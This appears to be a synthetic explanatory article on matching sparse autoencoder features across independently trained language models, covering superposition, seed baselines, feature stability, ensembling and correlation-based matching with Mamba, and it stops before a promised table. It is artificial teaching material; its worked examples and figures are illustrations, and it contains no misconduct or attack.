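# Matching sparse dictionary features across independently trained language models

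## Sparse dictionaries and the problem of moving a specification between models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set is the SAE's dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. People can interpret many features as concepts. For example, one becomes active on legal terms and another on Arabic script. Researchers usually train a new SAE for every language model they study, so each model has its own dictionary. Feature matching means finding which feature in one model's dictionary corresponds to which feature in another's.

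Researchers are interested in matching features across models partly for scientific reasons. If models that started from different random numbers end up with the same features, those features are less likely to be accidents of one training run. Matching could also save labour. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that under current practice a new model needs another SAE, another set of feature descriptions and another round of analysis. Anything built on the old features, such as a monitor or a rule, can't be used with the new model unless there is some way to carry it over.

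### Why neurons make poor units of comparison

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for each token, a list of numbers that has 2,048 entries in several models of about a billion parameters. The simplest way to compare two models would be to compare these vectors number by number. Where a model applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, researchers call those numbers neurons, and much early work tried to interpret them one at a time.

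Matching individual neurons between models mostly fails, because a typical neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the most similar neuron in another model responds to citations and cooking recipes, there is no right answer to whether the two match.

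The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as neighbouring features rarely occur together.

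Only *n* directions in *n* dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the resulting regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features. Elhage and colleagues noted that it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks.

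Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give a calculation with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on just one feature, three tokens remain equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two features, two tokens remain equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Responding to two features therefore gives the lower loss, although nothing here is in superposition.

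In either case the axes are the wrong place to look, because the architecture fixes the coordinate axes while training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not line up (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, the axes carry no meaning. Elhage and colleagues explain that if you apply any invertible matrix *M* to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before with different coordinates.

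Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that few neurons match across models. They took five copies of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, trained from different random starting points (*seeds*), and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. They then took each neuron's best correlation and subtracted what a random rotation of the neurons would have given. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model and about 4% of those in the small one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that the share rose slightly with more training, from under 5% at 100,000 steps to nearly 6% at 300,000. SAE features matched better than neurons when Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models that differed only in their seeds, with a median best correlation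 of 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the model's activation vector *x* into a long list *z* with one number per feature, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of *x*. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

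ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $z_i$ is the *activation* of feature *i* on this token, and column *i* of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's *decoder direction*, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The language model itself stays frozen while the SAE trains, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

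The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, is a constant λ times the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) keeps every direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its activations smaller.

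An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take a model with only two dimensions, set the biases to zero, and give the dictionary three features: medical advice with direction (1, 0), expressed uncertainty with direction (0.6, 0.8), and a request for consent with direction (0, 1). On some token the model's activation vector is (4.2, 1.6). Then

$$(4.2,\ 1.6) = 3\,(1,\ 0) + 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

so the token carries medical advice at strength 3 and uncertainty at strength 2. But this is only one way to write the vector. Medical advice at 4.2 plus a request for consent at 1.6 gives exactly the same sum. With more directions than dimensions there are always such alternatives, and the sparsity rule has to choose. The activations add up to 5 in the first version and 5.8 in the second, so the L1 penalty favours the first.

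The penalty also shrinks the activations. With λ = 0.32, the loss is lowest when the two activations are 2.9 and 1.9, slightly below their true values, because shrinking them this much reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by dropping the L1 term and using a *TopK* rule, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets all others to zero. Their TopK SAEs reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at equal sparsity, and they trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

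The standard score for reconstruction is *explained variance*, which Ognev and colleagues compute as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where *t* runs over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always answering with the average. Their separate SAEs for four models of roughly a billion parameters, each with 32,768 features and 128 of them active at a time, scored between 0.81 and 0.87. The missing part can matter more than those figures suggest. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A rule written in features has no hold on whatever the dictionary leaves out.

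The training loss does not measure meaning, so features are labeled after training. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages on which a feature is active and write a description of the feature. The model then predicted the feature's activations on other passages from that description alone, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Position* (2025) distinguishes concepts from features. It defines a concept as a description in ordinary language and calls a feature interpretable if its values track the presence of a single concept, which many features do not do.

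### What can differ between two dictionaries

The smallest possible change is to retrain the SAE with a different seed on the same language model and data. Even then, the new dictionary only partly matches the old one.

Two language models can also differ only in their seed. Gurnee and colleagues treat this as the smallest possible change to a model and use it to bound the similarity to expect under larger changes. Even this change removes the shared coordinates, so by the argument about the matrix *M*, a decoder direction in one model's residual stream doesn't indicate where to look in another's, even if both have the same number of dimensions. Models can also differ in their training data, so one may never have learned a concept that the other has. If their architectures differ, a layer in one model may have no obvious counterpart in the other.

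Differences in width and tokenizer cause more mechanical problems. Of the four models that Ognev and colleagues compare, three have activation vectors with 2,048 entries and the fourth has 1,152, and the angle between two vectors is undefined when they have different numbers of entries. Each model also has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the seventh token of a sentence in one model may be half of the sixth token in another. The typical magnitude of the vectors varies by a factor of roughly 1,000 across the four models. Whoever trains the SAEs also chooses their size, their sparsity and the layer they are trained on.

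A feature's index does not help identify its match in another model. Suppose we swap features 512 and 513 in a dictionary by exchanging their encoder rows, biases and decoder columns. The error and the penalty stay the same because the reconstruction is a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Training therefore does not favor any particular numbering, and the random initialization determines which one results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that two runs could learn the same dictionary under different indices.

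Published dictionaries look as haphazard as this predicts. The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries have labels about parts of names, actions, the letter W, the number 5 and legal terms. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) report a feature for sentence endings at number 12,378 of 36,864 in an SAE for the small model SmolLM2. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on one model. The feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) is number 45 in the smallest, but in the next size up, base64 is split among features 1544, 2357 and 2364. The smallest dictionary has 512 entries, numbered from zero, so it has no feature 512.

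### A rule written on three features

Suppose a health service runs a chatbot on model A and wants to catch answers that give medical advice without expressing any uncertainty or without asking for the patient's consent. Its engineers find three suitable features in model A's dictionary: number 512 for medical advice, 3077 for expressed uncertainty and 9140 for a request for consent. Let *m*, *u* and *c* be the highest activations that these features reach anywhere in an answer. The rule is then:

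$$\text{flag the answer if } m > 2 \text{ and } \min(u, c) < 1$$

This is a *concept-level specification*, a statement of what someone wants or forbids, written as a function of a model's features. Bricken and colleagues list this kind of monitoring as one use for features, along with changing a model's behaviour by changing feature values.

Even on model A, the rule depends on the dictionary as well as the model. If the whole answer were the two-dimensional token worked out earlier, the same internal state would break the rule for different reasons depending on how its vector was written. The first way (3, 2 and 0 for the three features) would break the rule because the consent-request feature is zero. The second (4.2, 0 and 1.6) would break it because the uncertainty feature is zero.

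Now the service replaces model A with model B. Copying the rule with its feature numbers unchanged would tie it to three arbitrary features of model B. The engineers need to *re-anchor* the rule, which means rewriting it in model B's features so that it still refers to the same things. They need a counterpart for each of the three features, and new thresholds, because an activation of 2 may not mean the same thing in model B. They also need to decide what to do if model B's dictionary has four features for medical advice, or none for consent. This is a special case of what Peter de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that the agent has since replaced.

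### Four levels of agreement

Two features can "match" in several senses. Here they are in increasing order of demand.

1. **The label.** Both features have the same description. This is cheap to check and weak as evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found three features that a hasty reader would all label "apostrophe", each active in different contexts, one of them on contractions such as "I'll" and another on ones such as "don't". Gerasimov and colleagues also cite earlier work that obtained plausible automatic labels from SAEs trained on language models with random weights. Two features labelled "medical advice" might respond to dosage instructions in model A and to any mention of a hospital in model B.

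2. **The tokens.** Both features are active in the same places in the same text. For the chatbot rule, this means that model B's features at least notice the same answers.

3. **The strength.** Where both are active, they rise and fall together. As Ognev and colleagues observe, two models can select the same features for a token and still assign them unrelated magnitudes. If that happens here, no choice of threshold will make the rule flag the same answers in both models.

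4. **The effect on the output.** Changing the feature changes what each model writes in the same way. One test is *ablation*: remove the feature's contribution and let the model run on. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated an apostrophe feature, the main result was a lower score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect from a feature that helps to write "let's".

The fourth level is also the hardest to measure. Bricken and colleagues compared features by their logit weights, which measure how much a feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. For a pair of Arabic-script features in two models, the activations correlated at 0.91 but the logit weights at only 0.23. Another pair, active on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative correlation in logit weights. Yet both features strongly promote the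 full stop that comes next, and they disagree only in their tiny effects on tokens that were unlikely anyway. When the researchers weighted the effects by the tokens that actually followed, agreement in effect correlated closely with agreement in activation, at least in these one-layer models.

The health service's use of the rule determines how far up the list a match has to reach. It needs the second and third levels to flag answers for a human reviewer, and the fourth to make model B ask for consent by turning up the consent feature.

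## How far two dictionaries of the same model agree

The easiest matching problem involves two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model with the same text, differing only in their random initial weights. Both dictionaries describe the same activation vectors in the same coordinates, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs. The rate at which their features match is the *seed baseline*, and the match rate between two different models is hard to interpret without it. If 40% of model A's features have a counterpart in model B, that is a poor result when two dictionaries of model A share 90% of their features, but about as good as can be expected when they share 42%.

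### From cosines to matched pairs

Both dictionaries use the same coordinates, so researchers can compare their decoder directions directly. They first scale every direction to length 1. The *cosine similarity* of feature *i* in one dictionary and feature *j* in the other is then the dot product $d_i \cdot d'_j$, which is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The table below shows invented cosines between three features of one dictionary and three unlabelled features, P, Q and R, of another.

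| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Dosage instructions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The simplest procedure gives each feature its *best match*, the most similar feature in the other dictionary. Medical advice and dosage instructions both get P, and uncertainty gets R. *One-to-one matching* uses each feature at most once and maximizes the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm can find this pairing without trying every possibility. Pairing medical advice with P and dosage instructions with Q gives a total of 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.95. Swapping P and Q raises the total to 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 2.15, so the algorithm separates medical advice from P, although they are the two most similar features in the table.

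Both procedures give every feature a partner, however poor, so researchers also set a threshold, usually 0.7. In the example, all three features pass it under best match but only two under one-to-one matching. Real dictionaries rarely produce such conflicts. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the share of matched features hardly changed when they used best matches instead of the Hungarian algorithm. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features that matched under either procedure matched under both.

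A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far from chance in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, by rotating one of two dictionaries at random. The rotation keeps the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other, and afterwards no pair reached 0.7. They also checked that real pairs respond to the same text. The activations of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second most similar feature.

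Two matched features can still differ considerably. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, only about half of one direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other.

### Two estimates of the seed baseline

Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between SAEs, once by their decoder directions and once by the encoder vectors that detect them. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

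The distribution of similarities had two peaks, one for features with a close counterpart and one for features whose assigned partner was more or less unrelated. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder runs gave the same partner and 0.33 where they gave different ones. By the strict rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Training more SAEs turned up counterparts for some of the rest, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight, and the best-fitting curve for the decline in unmatched features levels off above zero.

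Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Two dictionaries with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Keeping more features active per token also lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured agreement one feature at a time. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and 64 of them active per token. Taking one SAE as the anchor, they counted for each of its features how many of the other 95 dictionaries contain a best match of at least 0.7:

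$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

They call a feature *stable* if this reappearance rate is at least 0.95 (matches in at least 91 of the 95 dictionaries) and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05 (matches in at most four). They found that 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

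The average reappearance rate, the chance that a feature finds a match in one other dictionary, was about 75%. This is a closer equivalent to Paulo and Belrose's 42% than the 52% is, because the 52% counts only features that turn up in nearly every run. The gap between the two papers is therefore larger than comparing 52% with 42% suggests.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter, since it also requires the encoder vectors to match. Their dictionaries were twice as large, and they were trained on a different model and at a different place in it. The effect of size seems to depend on the model. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs on layer 7 of Pythia-160M, going from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47%, but at the same layer of GPT-2 it fell from 8% to 5%. Paulo and Belrose also trained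 on eight times as many tokens, which should have narrowed the gap.

Both studies used a threshold of 0.7 and trained their SAEs on data in a fixed order, so neither choice explains the gap. The shared order probably raises the measured agreement in both, though. Lim and colleagues, who also kept the order fixed, note that SAEs trained from different seeds are easier to match when they see the data in the same order.

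The seed baseline therefore has no single value, and anyone comparing two models needs to measure it with the same matching rule, dictionary size and sparsity as in the main comparison.

Even at the higher estimate, the health service from the previous section would probably lose at least one of the three features its rule needs if it retrained only model A's SAE. If each feature independently has a 75% chance of finding a match, the chance that all three do is 0.75³, or about 42%. At Paulo and Belrose's rate of 42% per feature, that chance falls to about 7%. If the engineers choose only features that reappear at least 95% of the time, it is at least 86%.

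### The features that do not reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the missing, or unstable, features matter by masking them, setting their activations to zero before decoding. Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the unstable features barely reduced explained variance, and it raised GPT-2's prediction loss only modestly when the model ran on the masked reconstructions. Masking the smaller number of stable features did considerably more damage on both measures.

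Stable and unstable features also differ in their automatic labels. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" is more common for stable features (32%, against 4% for unstable ones). A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor". One stable feature responds to words that indicate uncertainty, such as "potential" and "possible", which is close to what the health service's feature 3077 should detect.

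Some features that don't reappear are still specific and easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's features activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that label, a language model could identify which passages activated the feature with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and activated on fragments of words. The masking result doesn't show that such a feature is dispensable, because average loss on ordinary web text gives little weight to anything rare, and a monitor may be meant to catch something rare.

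A feature in one dictionary can also be missing from another that still captures the information it carried. Suppose a model's activations are spread evenly around a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets can represent any point in the plane using non-negative feature activations, but no features match, because the nearest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5.

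Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. They measured the *effective rank* of each set of features, roughly the number of dimensions the directions use. The effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable features from one seed also captured the unstable features from other seeds well, although few individual directions recurred. One would expect the same pattern if some concepts occupy several dimensions.

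To test whether this mechanism alone could produce instability, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly every time. Features in the plane reappeared at a rate of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs found the plane itself again much more reliably than chance.

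The artificial case is much cleaner than the real one. An effective rank of 59% in GPT-2 still means about 450 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises in this way. When a feature does, a rule written on it will have no counterpart in the next dictionary, though a combination of several features there may carry the same information.

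Two SAEs might also agree on features because of regularities in the text or the architecture, rather than because of what the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, most of the random model's features were unstable, while a large share of the trained model's features were stable. Automatic labels would not have exposed this difference, because many of the random model's features still scored highly. Reappearance across seeds is therefore better evidence than a good label that a feature reflects what the model has learned.

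### How much more data helps

Some of the disagreement comes from unfinished training. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, but at a slowing rate.

SAEs reconstruct activations well long before this process is over. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for three language models on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, BatchTopK SAEs (which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens) shared 2% of their features with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

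Yet even the SAEs trained on the smallest budget preserved the model's predictions almost completely. Ghosh and colleagues score this on a scale where 1 means the model predicts as well from the reconstructions as from its own activations, and 0 means it does no better than with the activations removed. On average, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored only 0.007 below the reference. Two dictionaries can therefore look equally good by reconstruction while sharing almost no features under the strict rule.

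The same study illustrates the risk of dropping the threshold. After 5 million tokens, one SAE had a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, diseases and research. The encoder and decoder matchings both paired it with the same feature in the reference dictionary, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, but that feature responds to mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols.

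These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. A similar problem affects Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind it that every SAE in the collection had the same seed, and they suspect that this inflated earlier results on matching features between layers.

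Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a fixed random fraction of it converge on the same features as the amount of data grows, provided that the training loss has only one best dictionary (apart from the order of its features) and that training finds it. The two sets of directions in the plane break the first condition. If both describe the data equally well, no amount of text will settle the choice between them. This could explain why the unstable share levels off above zero, although training that fails to find the best dictionary could have the same effect.

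### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single SAE which features are reliable, since few people will train 96 SAEs to find out. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features each on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with only one match, which makes the task somewhat easier.

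For each feature they computed six statistics from its own training run: how often it is active, how strongly it is active, how much the reconstruction error grows without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and its *neighbor crowding*, which is its average cosine similarity with the ten nearest features in the same dictionary. A logistic regression on all six ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The figure was 82% for crowding alone and 61% for activation frequency alone, which Song, Muhamed and colleagues had linked to consistency.

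Features in crowded regions were more stable across seeds than isolated features. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, with every seed finding the isolated directions but dividing crowded regions differently. They favour the explanation that crowded regions hold important concepts to which every run devotes many features, while isolated features are more often accidents of initialization. Another possibility is that a crowded region is bound to contain some neighbour that passes the threshold. Their activation data count against this, since matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

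GPT-2's unstable features spread over hundreds of dimensions and need not be crowded. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, where the unstable features are the ones packed into a plane.

The predictor also works on models it was not fitted to. Fitted on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, where a predictor fitted on that model's own labels scored 0.852. After Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's typical values, it scored 0.772 on GPT-2, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted on GPT-2's own labels. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. The predictor transferred less well between stages of training. When fitted after 50 million tokens of training, it scored 0.697 on the SAEs after a billion.

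In the same experiments, seeds agreed much less when the SAEs could use many features at once. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. With 256, 69% of the features were never active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. Adjusting the threshold didn't remove the difference, and near-duplicate features were too rare to explain it. The drop may be partly because Pythia-70M's activation vectors have only 512 entries. An SAE that can combine 256 directions to describe 512 numbers is barely constrained to be sparse, and many different dictionaries could reconstruct the activations.

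### Raising the agreement, and what it costs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE researchers should try to make dictionaries agree. If a feature disappears when the dictionary is retrained, a finding about it may apply only to one training run. Paulo and Belrose draw a different lesson from the disagreement. They see a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space, and they doubt that there is a single list of features the model truly uses. On that view, disagreement is not a defect. Under either view, though, a rule that must still apply after its dictionary is replaced needs consistent features.

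The type of SAE makes a large difference to how far two dictionaries agree. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
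|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty agree far more than TopK SAEs, as Paulo and Belrose also found. However, L1 SAEs either reconstruct worse or need many more active features. An L1 SAE with 91 active features reconstructs about as well as a TopK SAE with 32. JumpReLU seems to offer the better tradeoff here, since it matches the reconstruction of the densest TopK SAE with a third as many unstable features and only slightly more active ones.

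Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK training may have more local optima to get stuck in, because the TopK rule switches features on and off abruptly. The two-dimensional token from the previous section points to another possible reason. The L1 penalty was lower for one of the two exact ways to write it. Under a TopK rule with *k* = 2, both ways have the same loss, since both use two features and leave no error, so the seed can determine which one the dictionary learns.

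Other changes to training have hurt reconstruction more. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a loss that gives extra weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, which reduced instability but substantially lowered explained variance. They also tried archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to typical points in the training data. Fel and colleagues developed these for vision models, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get them to reconstruct competitively on text.

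Because each run finds only some of the features, another approach is to combine several runs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) describe two ways to do this in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*. In *naive bagging*, they train SAEs from different seeds and average their reconstructions, which they prove is equivalent to using one large SAE that contains all the features, with each activation divided by the number of SAEs. In *boosting*, they train each new SAE to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. In tests on three language models, the ensembles had better reconstruction and higher stability than a single SAE with the same total number of features.

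Both methods multiply the size of the dictionary. Bagging keeps near-copies of every feature that appears under several seeds, so the health service might have eight features for medical advice instead of one. Boosting is meant to avoid such copies, but its SAEs have to run one after another in both training and use.

Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs, discarded as duplicates any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the collection, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its labels scored better (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing features to change what a classifier detects.

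During that further training, some of the selected features became less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires several complete SAEs for each model. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that pooling runs can avoid the trade-off between stability and reconstruction, and they leave open whether a single run could.

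## Pairing features across models by when they activate

Separately trained language models have no common coordinate system, but they can process the same text. If the activations of a feature in model A and a feature in model B rise and fall on the same tokens, the two features probably respond to the same thing, whatever their directions.

To compare features this way, researchers run a large sample of text through both models and record every feature's activation on every token. Each feature then becomes a list of numbers, one per token. For feature *i* of model A, with activations $a_{i,t}$, and feature *j* of model B, with activations $b_{j,t}$, they compute the Pearson correlation over all *T* tokens:

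$$r_{ij} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (a_{i,t} - \bar{a}_i)(b_{j,t} - \bar{b}_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_j$ are the two features' mean activations, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations. The best match for feature *i* is the feature *j* with the highest correlation. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by 10 leaves the correlation unchanged, which helps when the two models' activations have very different magnitudes. Some methods that compare decoder directions also start from pairs found this way.

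In a hypothetical example, model A's medical-advice feature is active on only two tokens of a long text, each in a different answer. Three of model B's features are each active on one or both of those tokens and nowhere else.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Correlation with medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (model A) | 4 | 2 | |
| P (model B) | 8 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Q (model B) | 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
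| R (model B) | 4 | 0 | 0.89 |

The averages are close to zero because the features are almost always inactive, so only the two active tokens matter. For Q, the correlation is (4 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (√20 × √20) = 16/20. P is clearly the best match. But R scores higher than Q, even though R is inactive in the second answer and Q is active in both. The correlation depends on both which tokens the features share and how well their relative strengths match, and a single value doesn't distinguish the two.

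### From image filters to language-model features

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used this method on image-recognition networks in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of one network from different seeds, each about 59% accurate, and correlated their units over a standard set of test images. The correlation between a unit and its best match in another network ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so only some units had a close counterpart.

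When one-to-one matching paired a unit with something other than its best match, the resulting pair was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for human faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They also repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so the simpler correlation measure seemed good enough.

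In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Gurnee and colleagues brought the method to language models and called the few neurons that matched well *universal*. How well a neuron matched depended little on which other copy of GPT-2 they searched. On average, its best correlation was 0.05 higher in the most favourable copy than in the least favourable. The most common kind of universal neuron responded to one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found a universal neuron that responded most strongly to that letter on its own. Neurons that were universal at one point in training mostly remained so later, especially in the last layers.

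Bricken and colleagues then applied the same measurement to SAE features and found the higher median correlation reported in the first section. They suggest that a feature might match poorly either because the two dictionaries divided the same concept differently or because the two models learned different features. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which. They also describe agreement between models that differ only in their random seeds as the most minimal version of universality one could hope for.

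### Comparing a Transformer with Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger change, from Transformers to Mamba. Transformers such as GPT-2 and Pythia use attention to look back at earlier tokens. Mamba has no attention and instead carries a running state forward through the text, updating it at each token. It also has no close equivalent of a Transformer's neurons, but an SAE can decompose the residual stream of both.

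One study compared Pythia-160M (12 layers) with Mamba-130M (24 layers), which share a tokenizer, a training dataset and an activation vector size of 768. The researchers trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 24,576 features for every layer of each model. They then ran a million tokens through both models and searched the 589,824 features from all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature.

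Two easier comparisons put the result in context. In one, the candidates came from a second Pythia model trained from another seed. In the other, they came from a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia, so only the SAE seed differed. The table shows the average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match in each case, on three collections of text.

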